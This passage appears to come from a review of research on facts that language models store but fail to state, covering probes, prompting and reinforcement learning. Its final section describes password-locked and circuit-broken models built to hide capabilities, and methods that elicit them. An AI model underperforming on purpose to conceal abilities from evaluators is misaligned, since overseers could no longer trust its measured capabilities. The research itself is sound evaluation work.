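Models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but didn't know directly. Thinking helped with less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 have no such training, so Calderon and colleagues prompted them to reason step by step. By the figures in the table, this recovered about a third of GPT-4.1's missing facts and about a fifth of Gemma 3 27B's. With the prompt, the three larger Gemma models more often got at least one of eight answers right, but they were less often consistently right. Prompting a model to reason may therefore bring out less than training it to think, although the models also differ in size and training data.

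Calderon and colleagues compared questions worded much like Wikipedia with more conversational versions in 104 statistical tests, and found no significant effect after correcting for the number of tests. The tests compared overall success rates, so a new wording could still help a model recall some facts while making it miss others. But the results suggest that more conversational wording alone is unlikely to close a gap of 26 to 34 points.

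### Rare facts and reversed questions

Facts from obscure pages were harder to recall. Calderon and colleagues compared the fifth of facts whose pages had the most views with the fifth whose pages had the fewest. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. It directly recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. Thinking helped more with the rare facts and reduced the recall gap to 12.5 points.

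For the strongest models, most errors on the rare facts in WikiProfile seem to come from failed recall, rather than from missing storage as researchers had often assumed. Storage still depends on popularity, though. Gemini 3 Pro had failed to encode 0.5% of the popular facts and 5.5% of the rare ones, eleven times the rate, while direct recall failed a little more than twice as often on rare facts. The gap in storage looks small because the storage rates for both groups are close to 100%. On facts more obscure than these, missing storage could be the main problem even for the strongest models, as it still is for the smallest.

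Whether a model can state a fact it has encoded also depends on the direction of the question. Earlier work found that models trained on "A is B" often can't name A when asked about B, which is known as the reversal curse. In WikiProfile, GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions. Thinking helped GPT-5 more with reverse questions and cut the difference from 9 points to 2.

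With multiple choice, reverse questions became easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have stored the link in both directions and only fail to recall it in reverse. But the reverse question about Paterson lists Love and Money among its four options, so a model that has only learned to go from the band to its bassist could still answer it. The model could recall who played bass in each band listed and pick the one that matches Paterson, which turns the reverse question into several direct ones. The question also rules out one option, Friends Again, by saying that the band's founders had left that group. Recognising the answer shows that the model has stored the fact in some form, but not that it has stored a link from Paterson to the band.

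### Does the test separate storage from recall?

If a model could infer the answers from the Wikipedia text, the storage questions would overstate what it has stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a language model check every candidate fact, and only 36% passed. The checker had to reject facts that a model could get from common sense or an educated guess. One example of an unsuitable fact is which country lies on one side of the Strait of Hormuz, when the text gives the strait's Persian name.

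The filter still allowed some room for inference. Its instructions include, as an example of a suitable text, one about the Panathenaic Stadium in Athens, which hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of the "first modern Olympics" after its refurbishment. A model that had never read about the stadium could make a good guess from the city and the word "ceremonies". Paterson's name would be much harder to guess. Gemma 3 1B passed a storage question for only 14% of the facts, so few of the answers are obvious to a weak model, but stronger models are also better at guessing. Raising the threshold to 0.99 rules out lucky guesses but not reliable inferences, and the strongest models still had almost all the facts encoded at that level. A better check would use similar texts about events after the model's training, because the model could only answer correctly by inference.

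The definitions also make recall look worse than storage. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two storage questions, but as known only if it passes all four ordinary ones. Suppose the model had a 90% chance of passing each question, with or without the Wikipedia text, and the results were independent. It would pass at least one storage question for 99% of facts, but all four ordinary questions for only 66%. About a third of the facts would then count as stored but not known, even though the text made no difference.

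In practice, results on the same fact are related, so the true effect is smaller, but GPT-5's scores show that it is still considerable. GPT-5 failed at least one ordinary question for 35% of the facts it had encoded. The rate would be 17% if only the direct questions counted, which ask for the same answer as the storage questions. About half of the measured recall problem therefore comes from also requiring the reverse direction. The figures also imply that GPT-5 had trouble in both directions with only about 8% of these facts.

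It is reasonable to require all four for robust knowledge, since a model that can name a band's bassist but can't name the band when given the bassist has an obvious weakness. But a user who asks one question in one direction will see fewer failures than the profiles suggest.

The storage questions count as prompting alone, but an ordinary user can't copy this method. To give the model the right Wikipedia text, the user would have to find the page that contains the answer, and could then read the answer there. The storage results show that some prompt works for nearly every fact in the set, but they don't show how to write that prompt from the question alone. In generate-then-read and thinking, the model writes text meant to replace the missing Wikipedia text.

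### Ranking answers from the inside

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured storage from the network's internal state. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question q and a scoring method S, the degree of knowledge is

K(q, S) = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

If K is 1, the scoring method ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and they call this perfect knowledge.

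Some of the scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities. One uses the probability that the model produces the answer when asked the question, and another adjusts this for the answer's length. A third shows the model the question with a candidate answer and measures how much more likely it is to reply "correct" than "incorrect". The internal method uses a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. The model processes the question followed by a candidate answer, and the probe uses a weighted sum of the activations in one layer to estimate whether the answer is right.

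Asked which company makes the Volvo B58, Gemma 2 9B usually answered BMW. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same number. The methods scored six candidate answers as follows:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of producing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
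| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranked all the pairs correctly, so K is 1, even though the probe gave Volvo Buses less than a 50% chance of being right. This still qualifies as perfect knowledge because K depends only on the ranking, not on the probe's confidence.

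Gekhman and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with about 1,700 questions of four types from EntityQuestions. Each model answered each question 1,000 times, and the researchers added the right answer to the list if it had not come up. For every model and question type, the probe scored higher than the best method based on outputs, a difference the researchers call hidden knowledge. The probe's score was 40% higher on average, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. These gaps are relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 counts as 40%, and the average does not mean that models hide 40% of their facts.

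Partial knowledge also raises K. Suppose a model knows only that a book's author was Japanese, and half of the wrong candidates are not Japanese. It can rank the right author above all of those, and above half of the others by chance. K is then 0.75, even though the model does not know who wrote the book.

Gekhman and colleagues also used a stricter measure, perfect knowledge, which requires ranking the right answer above every wrong one. For 56% of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 answers was right, but when the researchers added the right answer, the probe sometimes ranked it above all the wrong ones. The paper's introduction puts these cases at 9% of all questions. A later count gives 7.2%, but it includes only cases where the model's probability of producing the right answer was below 1%. In a separate experiment, the probe picked the final answer, and adding the right answer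 to the list when it was missing raised accuracy from 23.7% to 32.0%. That gain of about 8 points is consistent with the other two figures.

These cases are a minority. For about five in six of the questions that the models never got right, the probe didn't rank the right answer first either, so the simplest explanation is that the models had not stored those facts. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples also raised the score only slightly, from 21.2% for a single greedy answer to 23.7%.

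A cruder way to look for unstated facts is to check the tokens a model nearly chose. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3 8B's most probable token matched the right answer for 17.2% of questions based on the database DBpedia, and that one of its top five matched for 57.9%. But they counted any token that shared three consecutive letters with the answer as a match, so "ing" would match "Washington". When they checked the top 100 tokens on questions about films and books, the 8B model also scored higher than the 70B model, which is odd for a measure of stored knowledge.

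In their other, more useful experiment, Tao and colleagues blocked the answer "unsure", which the prompt had allowed. Llama 3 70B's accuracy on the best-known DBpedia subjects rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. Some of the new correct answers may be guesses, but the option to answer "unsure" had evidently kept the model from giving many correct answers.

### What the probe may have learned

A probe is itself a trained model, so it could learn to do the task instead of detecting what the language model has stored. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions that did not appear in the test, and they kept names in the training questions about marriages from reappearing as test answers. They also used mainly questions that the model could answer, and paired its right answer with a wrong one to the same question. Otherwise the probe might have learned to detect whether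 the model was familiar with the subject, rather than which answer was right. Halving the training data made little difference, so the probe was probably not learning many separate facts.

A probe on a model's internal state could still have learned what right answers tend to look like. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found this problem in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, where small models wrote conclusions to logic puzzles. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the features scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

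*Inside-Out* may have a similar weakness. All the right answers used to train its probe matched the database's wording exactly. The wrong answers came from sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common and can produce odd text. The probe might therefore favour answers that look like database entries, and the right answers the researchers added by hand came from the same database. In the Volvo example, both right answers also repeat a word from the question. Scoring the same candidates with a classifier that uses only their text would show how much these cues contribute.

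In another experiment by Villuri and colleagues, knowledge missing from a model's answers was still detectable in its output scores. Qwen3-0.6B had to judge whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe could separate valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.964, and the gap between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" did so almost as well, at 0.887. The model always scored "yes" higher, but the gap was generally wider for valid conclusions. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and so did putting four solved examples in the prompt. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

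A preference for "yes" that raises every candidate's score equally can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the answers. Villuri and colleagues also studied logic and mazes, not recalled facts. But their results show that a prompt with a few examples can recover most of what looks like hidden knowledge, at least when the model only has to say yes or no.

Other studies disagree about whether probes find a general signal of truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements also work on logical variations and short questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) finds that probes fail on tasks very different from the one they were trained on, and that probes for different tasks have little in common. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also finds them more fragile than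 earlier work assumed. The probe in *Inside-Out* was tested on an easier case, since its training and test questions were of the same four types. Its results show that the internal state carries some information about right answers to such questions, but not that the model uses this information when it answers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* raises the same doubt about its own probes.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that probes consistently picked the right option more often than the models themselves did. The models were shown the right answer among the options. Similarly, the probe in *Inside-Out* uses the network's internal state after the network has processed a candidate answer. Both experiments therefore measure recognition. A model may respond differently to the right name once it appears, yet be unable to produce that name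 from the question alone.

### Out of reach, or waiting for the right context

Gekhman and colleagues see the answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples as evidence of a basic limitation in how language models generate text. Calderon and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Inside-Out*, suggest instead that a model may be able to state facts that seem accessible only from the inside if it is given the right context, which the question didn't provide.

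The *Inside-Out* results don't rule out that a different prompt could bring out these facts. All 1,000 samples came from the same prompt, with one wording of the question, no background text and no thinking before the answer. Taking more samples shows more of what the model might say after that prompt, but it doesn't test other prompts. The formal definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal method to beat every possible method based on outputs, but the experiment compared it with only three. Of those three, asking the model to judge a proposed answer worked best in every test, so changing the prompt had already revealed knowledge that the probability of producing the answer did not.

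*Thinking to Recall* used the same four types of question with larger models and found gains from thinking, which also supports the idea that context matters. Wikipedia text worked on WikiProfile, but a suitable context may not exist for the facts in *Inside-Out*. *Inside-Out* used smaller models and questions built from database entries, and some of the facts may never have appeared in a passage that the model could continue.

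Testing both measures on the same facts could settle the disagreement. Researchers could take the answers that a probe ranks first but the model never produces, and prompt the model with the kind of text that normally precedes them. If the model then produces the answers, the original prompt was the obstacle. If it doesn't, the probe may have picked up signs of a right answer without the model having stored the fact, or the model may have stored the fact in a form that lets it recognize the answer but not recall it. To distinguish between these two explanations, researchers would need a model whose stored facts they already knew.

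## Training that draws out facts without teaching them

Another way to look for stored facts is to train a model on some questions and test it on others. If the model gives more correct answers after training that never supplied them, it may have already stored them. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, did this with three chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B). The models had to answer with a single name or phrase, without reasoning first, and reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers. The questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and SimpleQA, with 2,000 to 10,000 training questions per set. Yang and colleagues removed any test questions they found that asked for the same fact as a training question.

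### How rewards strengthen a rare answer

The training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. For each training question, it works as follows:

1. The model samples five answers at random from its own probabilities.
2. A second model, Qwen2.5 72B, compares each answer with the answer key and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
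3. The procedure compares each reward with the average of the group. If r is an answer's reward, its advantage is (r − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. The procedure adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely. It limits the size of each change.

Suppose one of the five answers is correct. The average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct answer has an advantage of +2 and each wrong one has −0.5. If four of the five are correct, each correct answer gets only +0.5. Training therefore reinforces correct answers most strongly when they are rare. If all five are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the question on that pass. Training goes through the questions eight times, so the model may still learn from that question on a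 later pass.

### Scores before and after training

Yang and colleagues compared GRPO with three other kinds of training on the same questions. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on the answer key. Rejection fine-tuning sampled five answers per question, trained the model on one of the correct ones, and repeated this for up to 15 rounds. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained the model to prefer the right answer to its own most common wrong one. The table shows the percentage of test questions each version answered correctly.

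| Model and question set | Before | Supervised | Rejection | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions | 30.15 | 29.45 | 36.70 | 30.48 | 46.39 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 63.54 | 62.35 | 65.21 | 64.40 | 69.89 |
| Llama, PopQA | 23.52 | 29.52 | 27.75 | 24.49 | 31.44 |
| Llama, SimpleQA | 5.43 | 5.43 | 5.52 | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| OLMo, Natural Questions | 22.79 | 25.39 | 25.33 | 23.06 | 36.91 |
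| OLMo, TriviaQA | 54.86 | 57.67 | 59.63 | 55.62 | 65.85 |
| OLMo, PopQA | 21.07 | 25.74 | 25.93 | 21.28 | 27.48 |
| OLMo, SimpleQA | 3.56 | 3.88 | 3.65 | 3.88 | 4.33 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 21.42 | 23.67 | 27.03 | 22.94 | 34.12 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 49.39 | 51.79 | 53.65 | 52.43 | 59.94 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 16.96 | 22.07 | 21.16 | 17.82 | 22.27 |
| Qwen, SimpleQA | 4.15 | 3.97 | 4.01 | 4.15 | 3.88 |

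GRPO raised scores by an average of 27% relative to the starting scores. That average includes SimpleQA, where nothing helped. The models rarely answered a SimpleQA question correctly before training, so most groups of five answers contained no correct answer to reward. On the other three sets, the average gain was 36%, or about 10 percentage points. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, did about as well as GRPO on Natural Questions.

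Supervised fine-tuning did much better on PopQA than on the other sets, achieving about three quarters of GRPO's gain for Llama and OLMo and nearly all of it for Qwen. PopQA's questions are built from templates, so the training answers may have taught the models what kind of answer each template needs. The results on Natural Questions and TriviaQA are therefore better evidence that GRPO has an effect that supervised fine-tuning lacks.

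Yang and colleagues also tried two methods that don't change the weights. In majority voting, the untrained model answered each question 32 times and the most common answer won. This barely helped, and varying the number of votes from 8 to 64 made little difference. Voting selects the answer that the model already favors, so it can't recover a correct answer that the model gives only one time in ten. A chain-of-thought prompt, which told the model to recall relevant facts step by step before answering, helped more. But its benefit varied between models and question sets, and was well below GRPO's on all three sets where GRPO worked.

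### Where the new correct answers came from

To test whether the trained models were giving answers they could already produce before training, Yang and colleagues took the test questions each model had originally got wrong, sampled 128 answers to each from the untrained model, and counted the correct ones. They then checked which of these questions the trained model got right with greedy decoding. On Natural Questions, training fixed about 52% of the questions whose right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times among the samples, and about 84% when it had appeared at least 65 times. When the right answer had never appeared, training fixed only 6% to 13%.

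A model may be able to produce an answer that never appears in 128 samples. An answer with a 1% chance per sample has a 28% chance of not appearing in any of them. Some of the answers in that last group may have been only slightly rarer than those in the adjacent group.

The second piece of evidence is pass@k. With one or two tries, the trained models often did as well on Natural Questions as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32. The gap narrowed with more tries and was small by 256. Yang and colleagues conclude that training mostly raises the probability of answers the model was unlikely to give, rather than adding new ones. Similar results in mathematics started a wider argument over whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. *DeepSeekMath* had found that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of majority votes but not pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize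 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that untrained models caught up with and overtook trained ones when given tens or hundreds of tries.

For facts, catching up at 256 tries is weaker evidence than it looks, because more tries also produce more lucky guesses. Even with 1,000 equally likely candidates, a guesser has a 23% chance of hitting the answer in 256 tries. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) shows how large this effect can be on four-option questions about mock politeness. After GRPO, the model's pass@16 was 31.4 points above its greedy score, but correcting for chance reduced the difference to 4.2 points. The distortion should be smaller for most factual questions, which have more than four plausible answers.

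Guessing explains the repair rates less well. Suppose a model had ten candidates, each with a 10% chance, and no information about which was right. Training on other questions might change which candidate came first, but the new first choice would be right only about a tenth of the time. The observed rate at that level was about half, so either the model had some information that favored the right answer, or its original answer was a version of the right one that the grader had rejected.

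### Why the hardest questions helped most

Yang and colleagues then asked which training questions produced the improvement. They sorted the questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA by how often the model answered them correctly in 128 samples before this training, then trained separate models on subsets of equal size. The table shows how much of the gain from training on the full data each subset produced, averaged over the three models and two question sets.

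| Correct answers in 128 samples | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

Questions with no correct sample made up only about 18% of the training data. The 83% means that training on them alone works nearly as well as training on everything. It doesn't mean that they cause five sixths of the improvement in ordinary training, since the three shares add up to far more than 100%. Training on them together with the middle group achieved the full gain.

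A model can learn from questions it seems always to get wrong, because with enough of them it will sometimes get one right. Suppose the chance of a correct answer to each is 1 in 500. The model then has a 77% chance of giving no correct answer to a question in 128 samples. Training samples 40 answers to each question, five on each of eight passes, which gives about an 8% chance of at least one success. Among 1,800 such questions, about 140 would produce a reward even if the model never improved. GRPO gives a lone correct answer a large advantage, so each success makes the next one more likely. The average reward on these questions did start close to zero and rise steadily. The model has little left to learn from questions it nearly always gets right.

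Yang and colleagues take the rising rewards as a sign that the model had stored some of these facts. But rewards also give the model information about which answers are correct, so it can learn an answer it didn't know by trial and error. Better scores on the training questions can therefore reflect new knowledge. The held-out test questions are better evidence of stored knowledge, because the model never got a reward for answering them.

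### Did training reveal facts or teach them?

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) splits a model's accuracy into two factors, storage and access:

P(correct) = P(stored) × P(stated | stored)

This leaves out lucky guesses. Including them gives

P(correct) = P(stored) × P(stated | stored) + P(not stored) × P(guessed | not stored)

If GRPO works by improving recall, it makes a model more likely to state a fact it has stored. But scores on new questions would also rise if the models became better at guessing, or if training had taught them some of the test facts. Scores could also rise without any of these changes if the grader gave the new answers higher marks for reasons other than correctness.

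The grader was not too lenient. Yang and colleagues had people check 200 answers by Llama and Qwen, half from before training and half from after. The people rejected 80 of them, and the grading model had rejected all 80 as well. It was too strict, however, and more so before training:

| | Correct according to people | Correct according to the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 100 answers before training | 56 | 45 |
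| 100 answers after training | 64 | 59 |

The number of correct answers rose by 14 in the grader's count but by only 8 in the human count. In this sample, about two fifths of the apparent gain came from answers that were easier for the grader to accept. The check shows only that the grader did not mark the models' wrong answers as correct, although Yang and colleagues present it as confirmation that the gains are genuine. With 100 answers at each stage, it is also too small to establish how much of the full gain is real.

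Other experiments confirm that answer style can have a large effect on scores. Ma and Hewitt trained the thinking model GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning, and its exact-match score on TriviaQA rose by 27.1 points, from 36.5% to 63.6%. When another model first extracted the answer from the surrounding text, the score rose by only 9.9 points, from 60.1% to 70.0%. Training can also make style worse. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions, and its exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. They examined 300 answers that had been right before fine-tuning but failed afterward, and found that 77% failed because of formatting or wordiness. Putting four solved examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the 300.

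Answer style probably doesn't explain the whole gain in *Beyond Reasoning*. Supervised fine-tuning also trained the models on thousands of answers in the expected form, yet Llama's score on Natural Questions fell slightly. This comparison isn't a perfect control, because training a model on unfamiliar facts can damage its existing knowledge.

Better guessing is also unlikely to explain the whole 16-point gain. Before training, Llama got about 70% of Natural Questions wrong. Even if it had stored none of those answers, it would have had to guess an extra 23% of them correctly to produce that gain. That is a lot for open questions, though guessing could account for part of the gain. Giving common answers can earn some points by itself. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) found that always answering "2" scored 2.7% on one set of mathematics problems, and that the ten most popular answers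 together covered about a fifth of the problems. Ma and Hewitt also noticed that their trained model sometimes seemed just to guess more accurately, often naming the right answer earlier in its thinking instead of recalling more.

The third possibility is that the training questions revealed some test answers. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues found up to ten similar training questions for each test question and used a language model to check whether any asked for the same fact. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions and 511 of the 11,313 from TriviaQA. But they deliberately kept pairs with the same answer but different subjects. In their example, one question asks who wrote the *Harry Potter* books and the other asks who created Hermione Granger. A model rewarded for answering J. K. Rowling to one might well give that answer to the other.

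Overlap of this kind should also help supervised fine-tuning, but supervised fine-tuning improved scores little on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Training on one question set also improved scores on the others, except SimpleQA, even though the sets differ in topics and wording. Both results suggest that leaked answers are a minor factor.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) separated training facts from test facts more strictly in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*. They counted how often the subject and answer of each PopQA question appeared together in a large collection of training text. They trained the model on questions it couldn't answer and whose subject and answer never appeared together. They then tested it on questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, but which it had got wrong in three attempts. No type of relation,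 such as birthplace or author, occurred in both groups.

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's score on the test questions from 0% to 10.1%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions raised it to only 0.96%. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters reached 7.05% with reinforcement learning and 0.64% with supervised fine-tuning. The scores started at zero because Zhang and colleagues chose questions that the models had failed, so the models might have got a few right by chance on another attempt. But chance would also have helped the models given supervised fine-tuning, and they gained less than a point. The result is good evidence that training on some facts can improve access to others, though the models still failed to recall about nine in ten of these frequent facts.

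The two studies disagree about why reinforcement learning works. Yang and colleagues credit the combination of learning from the model's own samples and from wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues found that wrong answers added little. In their study, training only on correct samples reached 9.62% when it used fresh samples for every batch, but 2.40% when it reused samples generated before training. Yang and colleagues generated new samples once per round, which may be why their rejection fine-tuning did worse.

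Reinforcement learning does badly when the model lacks the facts. Hou, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, tested it on facts that were new to a 4-billion-parameter model. A version of their method that learned only from the model's own samples averaged 1.83%. Adding the correct answer to each group of samples raised the average to 35.11%.

These results make improved recall the best explanation for a good part of the gain on new questions, but they don't show that the model had stored any particular fact. Calderon and colleagues point out that easier recall should help only with facts that pass a storage test, and should make the model consistently answer them correctly. Researchers could check this directly by running the Wikipedia test from Calderon and colleagues on the models before this training, using the questions the models answered correctly only afterward.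 Yang and colleagues measured only how often the right answer appeared in samples, which they acknowledge can't prove whether a fact is stored.

### What the prompts left unused

Before training, the direct prompt brought out 62% to 65% as many correct answers on Natural Questions as it did afterwards, about 76% as many on PopQA, and 82% to 91% as many on TriviaQA. Even allowing for the strict grader, the prompts that Yang and colleagues tried seem to have missed a large share of the correct answers that these small models could give after training. A better prompt might not recover all of them, because training can change a network in ways that no prompt can.

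But *Beyond Reasoning* tested few prompts. It didn't try solved examples or generate-then-read, and there is some evidence that such prompts would have done better. In the developers' own tests, reported in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), OLMo 2 7B scored 36.9 on Natural Questions and 78.0 on TriviaQA with solved examples in the prompt. Those figures are for the version without chat training, and the scoring gave partial credit, so they aren't directly comparable with the 22.79% and 54.86% in *Beyond Reasoning*. *Llama 2* (2023) gives a cleaner comparison for an older model. The 7-billion-parameter version's exact-match score on Natural Questions rose from 16.4% with no examples to 29.5% with the most examples tested. Some of that rise must come from learning the format, as some of the gain from training does.

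More specific instructions can help too. Zhang and colleagues wrote a prompt that told models to work through related people, places or categories before answering. With majority voting over three runs, it raised DeepSeek-V3's score on PopQA from 43.0% to 56.9%. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason, scored 51.3% when asked directly and also 56.9% with the prompt. On multiple-choice questions about medical codes, the prompt cut R1's lead over V3 from 24 points to 7.5. The two models differ in more than their reinforcement learning, so the original gap can't all be due to that. Smaller models did not always catch up. On PopQA, the prompt raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 25.2% to 31.0%, but its reasoning counterpart scored 38.6% when asked directly.

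Larger models that answer without thinking show much the same pattern as smaller ones. GRPO raised Qwen2.5's score on Natural Questions from 25.2% to 41.9% with 14 billion parameters, from 27.9% to 42.1% with 32 billion, and from 34.6% to 49.6% with 72 billion. After GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter version scored almost as high as the 72-billion-parameter version did without it.

Models that already reason before answering seem to have less to gain. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA, and its Natural Questions score, measured on extracted answers, rose by 4.2 points, compared with 12 to 17 in *Beyond Reasoning*. Its SimpleQA score rose by 0.6. The comparison with *Beyond Reasoning* is rough, since the models and grading differed and GPT-OSS-20B was trained on a different question set. For GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, Ma and Hewitt tested only the prompt "think step-by-step", which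 added 0.7 points on TriviaQA and 1.1 on Natural Questions. These small gains don't show that GPT-5.2 had little left to recall, since most of its remaining errors on WikiProfile were recall failures.

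## Tests on models whose hidden abilities are known

When a new prompt or more training raises a model's score only slightly, the method may be weak, or the model may have had little hidden ability to bring out. Nobody can tell which with an ordinary model, because nobody knows the best score it can reach. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password is the best the model can reach, and a method is measured by how close it gets to that score without the password.

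They count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. This excludes prompts that supply the ability, such as one that includes a French-English dictionary when the task is to translate French words.

Researchers often report the share of the hidden ability that a method recovers:

recovery = (score with the method − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

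If a model scores 5% when locked and 85% with the password, a method that raises its score to 45% has recovered half of the lost performance. This figure can be misleading on multiple-choice questions, because some locks make a model pick wrong options and push its score below chance. If the same model started guessing among four options, it would score 25%, which would count as a 25% recovery even though the method had brought out no knowledge.

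### Unlocking by fine-tuning

Greenblatt and colleagues used a password to lock models of about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, and answering MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. They then fine-tuned the models on good answers without using the password.

On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. One example can't teach a model to program, so this is good evidence that the training brought out a skill the model already had. Recovering the ability on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer gives the model more information than MMLU's single letter and is harder to memorise.

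Training on one branch of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, also unlocked the others equally well. In a model locked on both code and mathematics, demonstrations of one helped unlock the other. This usually worked even when each subject had its own password, though results on MMLU varied by subject.

Fine-tuning did worse when the demonstrations were poor. Locked models trained on answers by Llama 7B did better than Llama 7B itself but often stayed far below their ceiling, no matter how many answers were used. Fine-tuning also fell short on explaining code errors, probably because the models couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. The shortfall almost disappeared when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked one had learned to imitate.

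Reinforcement learning without demonstrations recovered most of the ability on code and code errors. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. Reinforcement learning failed on models locked to produce random tokens.

A lock added late in training might be so shallow that almost any further training breaks it. Even training on the weak model's answers slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks, which is some evidence of this. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also trained small networks with the lock in place from the start, on a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. These networks needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but still only a small number.

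### The Elicitation Game

*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper by Hofstätter and colleagues, extended the comparison to methods that don't change the model's weights. One was putting solved examples in the prompt. Another was prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's answer, such as a phrase that commits it to the correct option, and the model continues from there. Both count as prompting alone, although most chat services don't let users prefill. A third method, activation steering, adds a vector to the network's internal state while it runs. The paper tested these methods and fine-tuning on password-locked models and on circuit-broken models, which were trained further to disrupt their internal state when the password was missing.

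*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises the results that led Hofstätter and colleagues to recommend fine-tuning. Prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, while steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked on code generation.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) retested the multiple-choice models. The table gives accuracy in percent, not the share of the hidden ability recovered. The fine-tuning figures are averages over five runs.

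| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

Both kinds of prompt beat fine-tuning on the password-locked models. Prompting was less reliable on the circuit-broken models, where three of its four scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The weak fine-tuning results don't contradict the earlier recommendation, because Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations in their main experiments, and the MMLU results of Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice tasks need hundreds. Fine-tuning worked much better for Le and colleagues, recovering 90% to 103% of the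 hidden ability in eleven password-locked models of their own.

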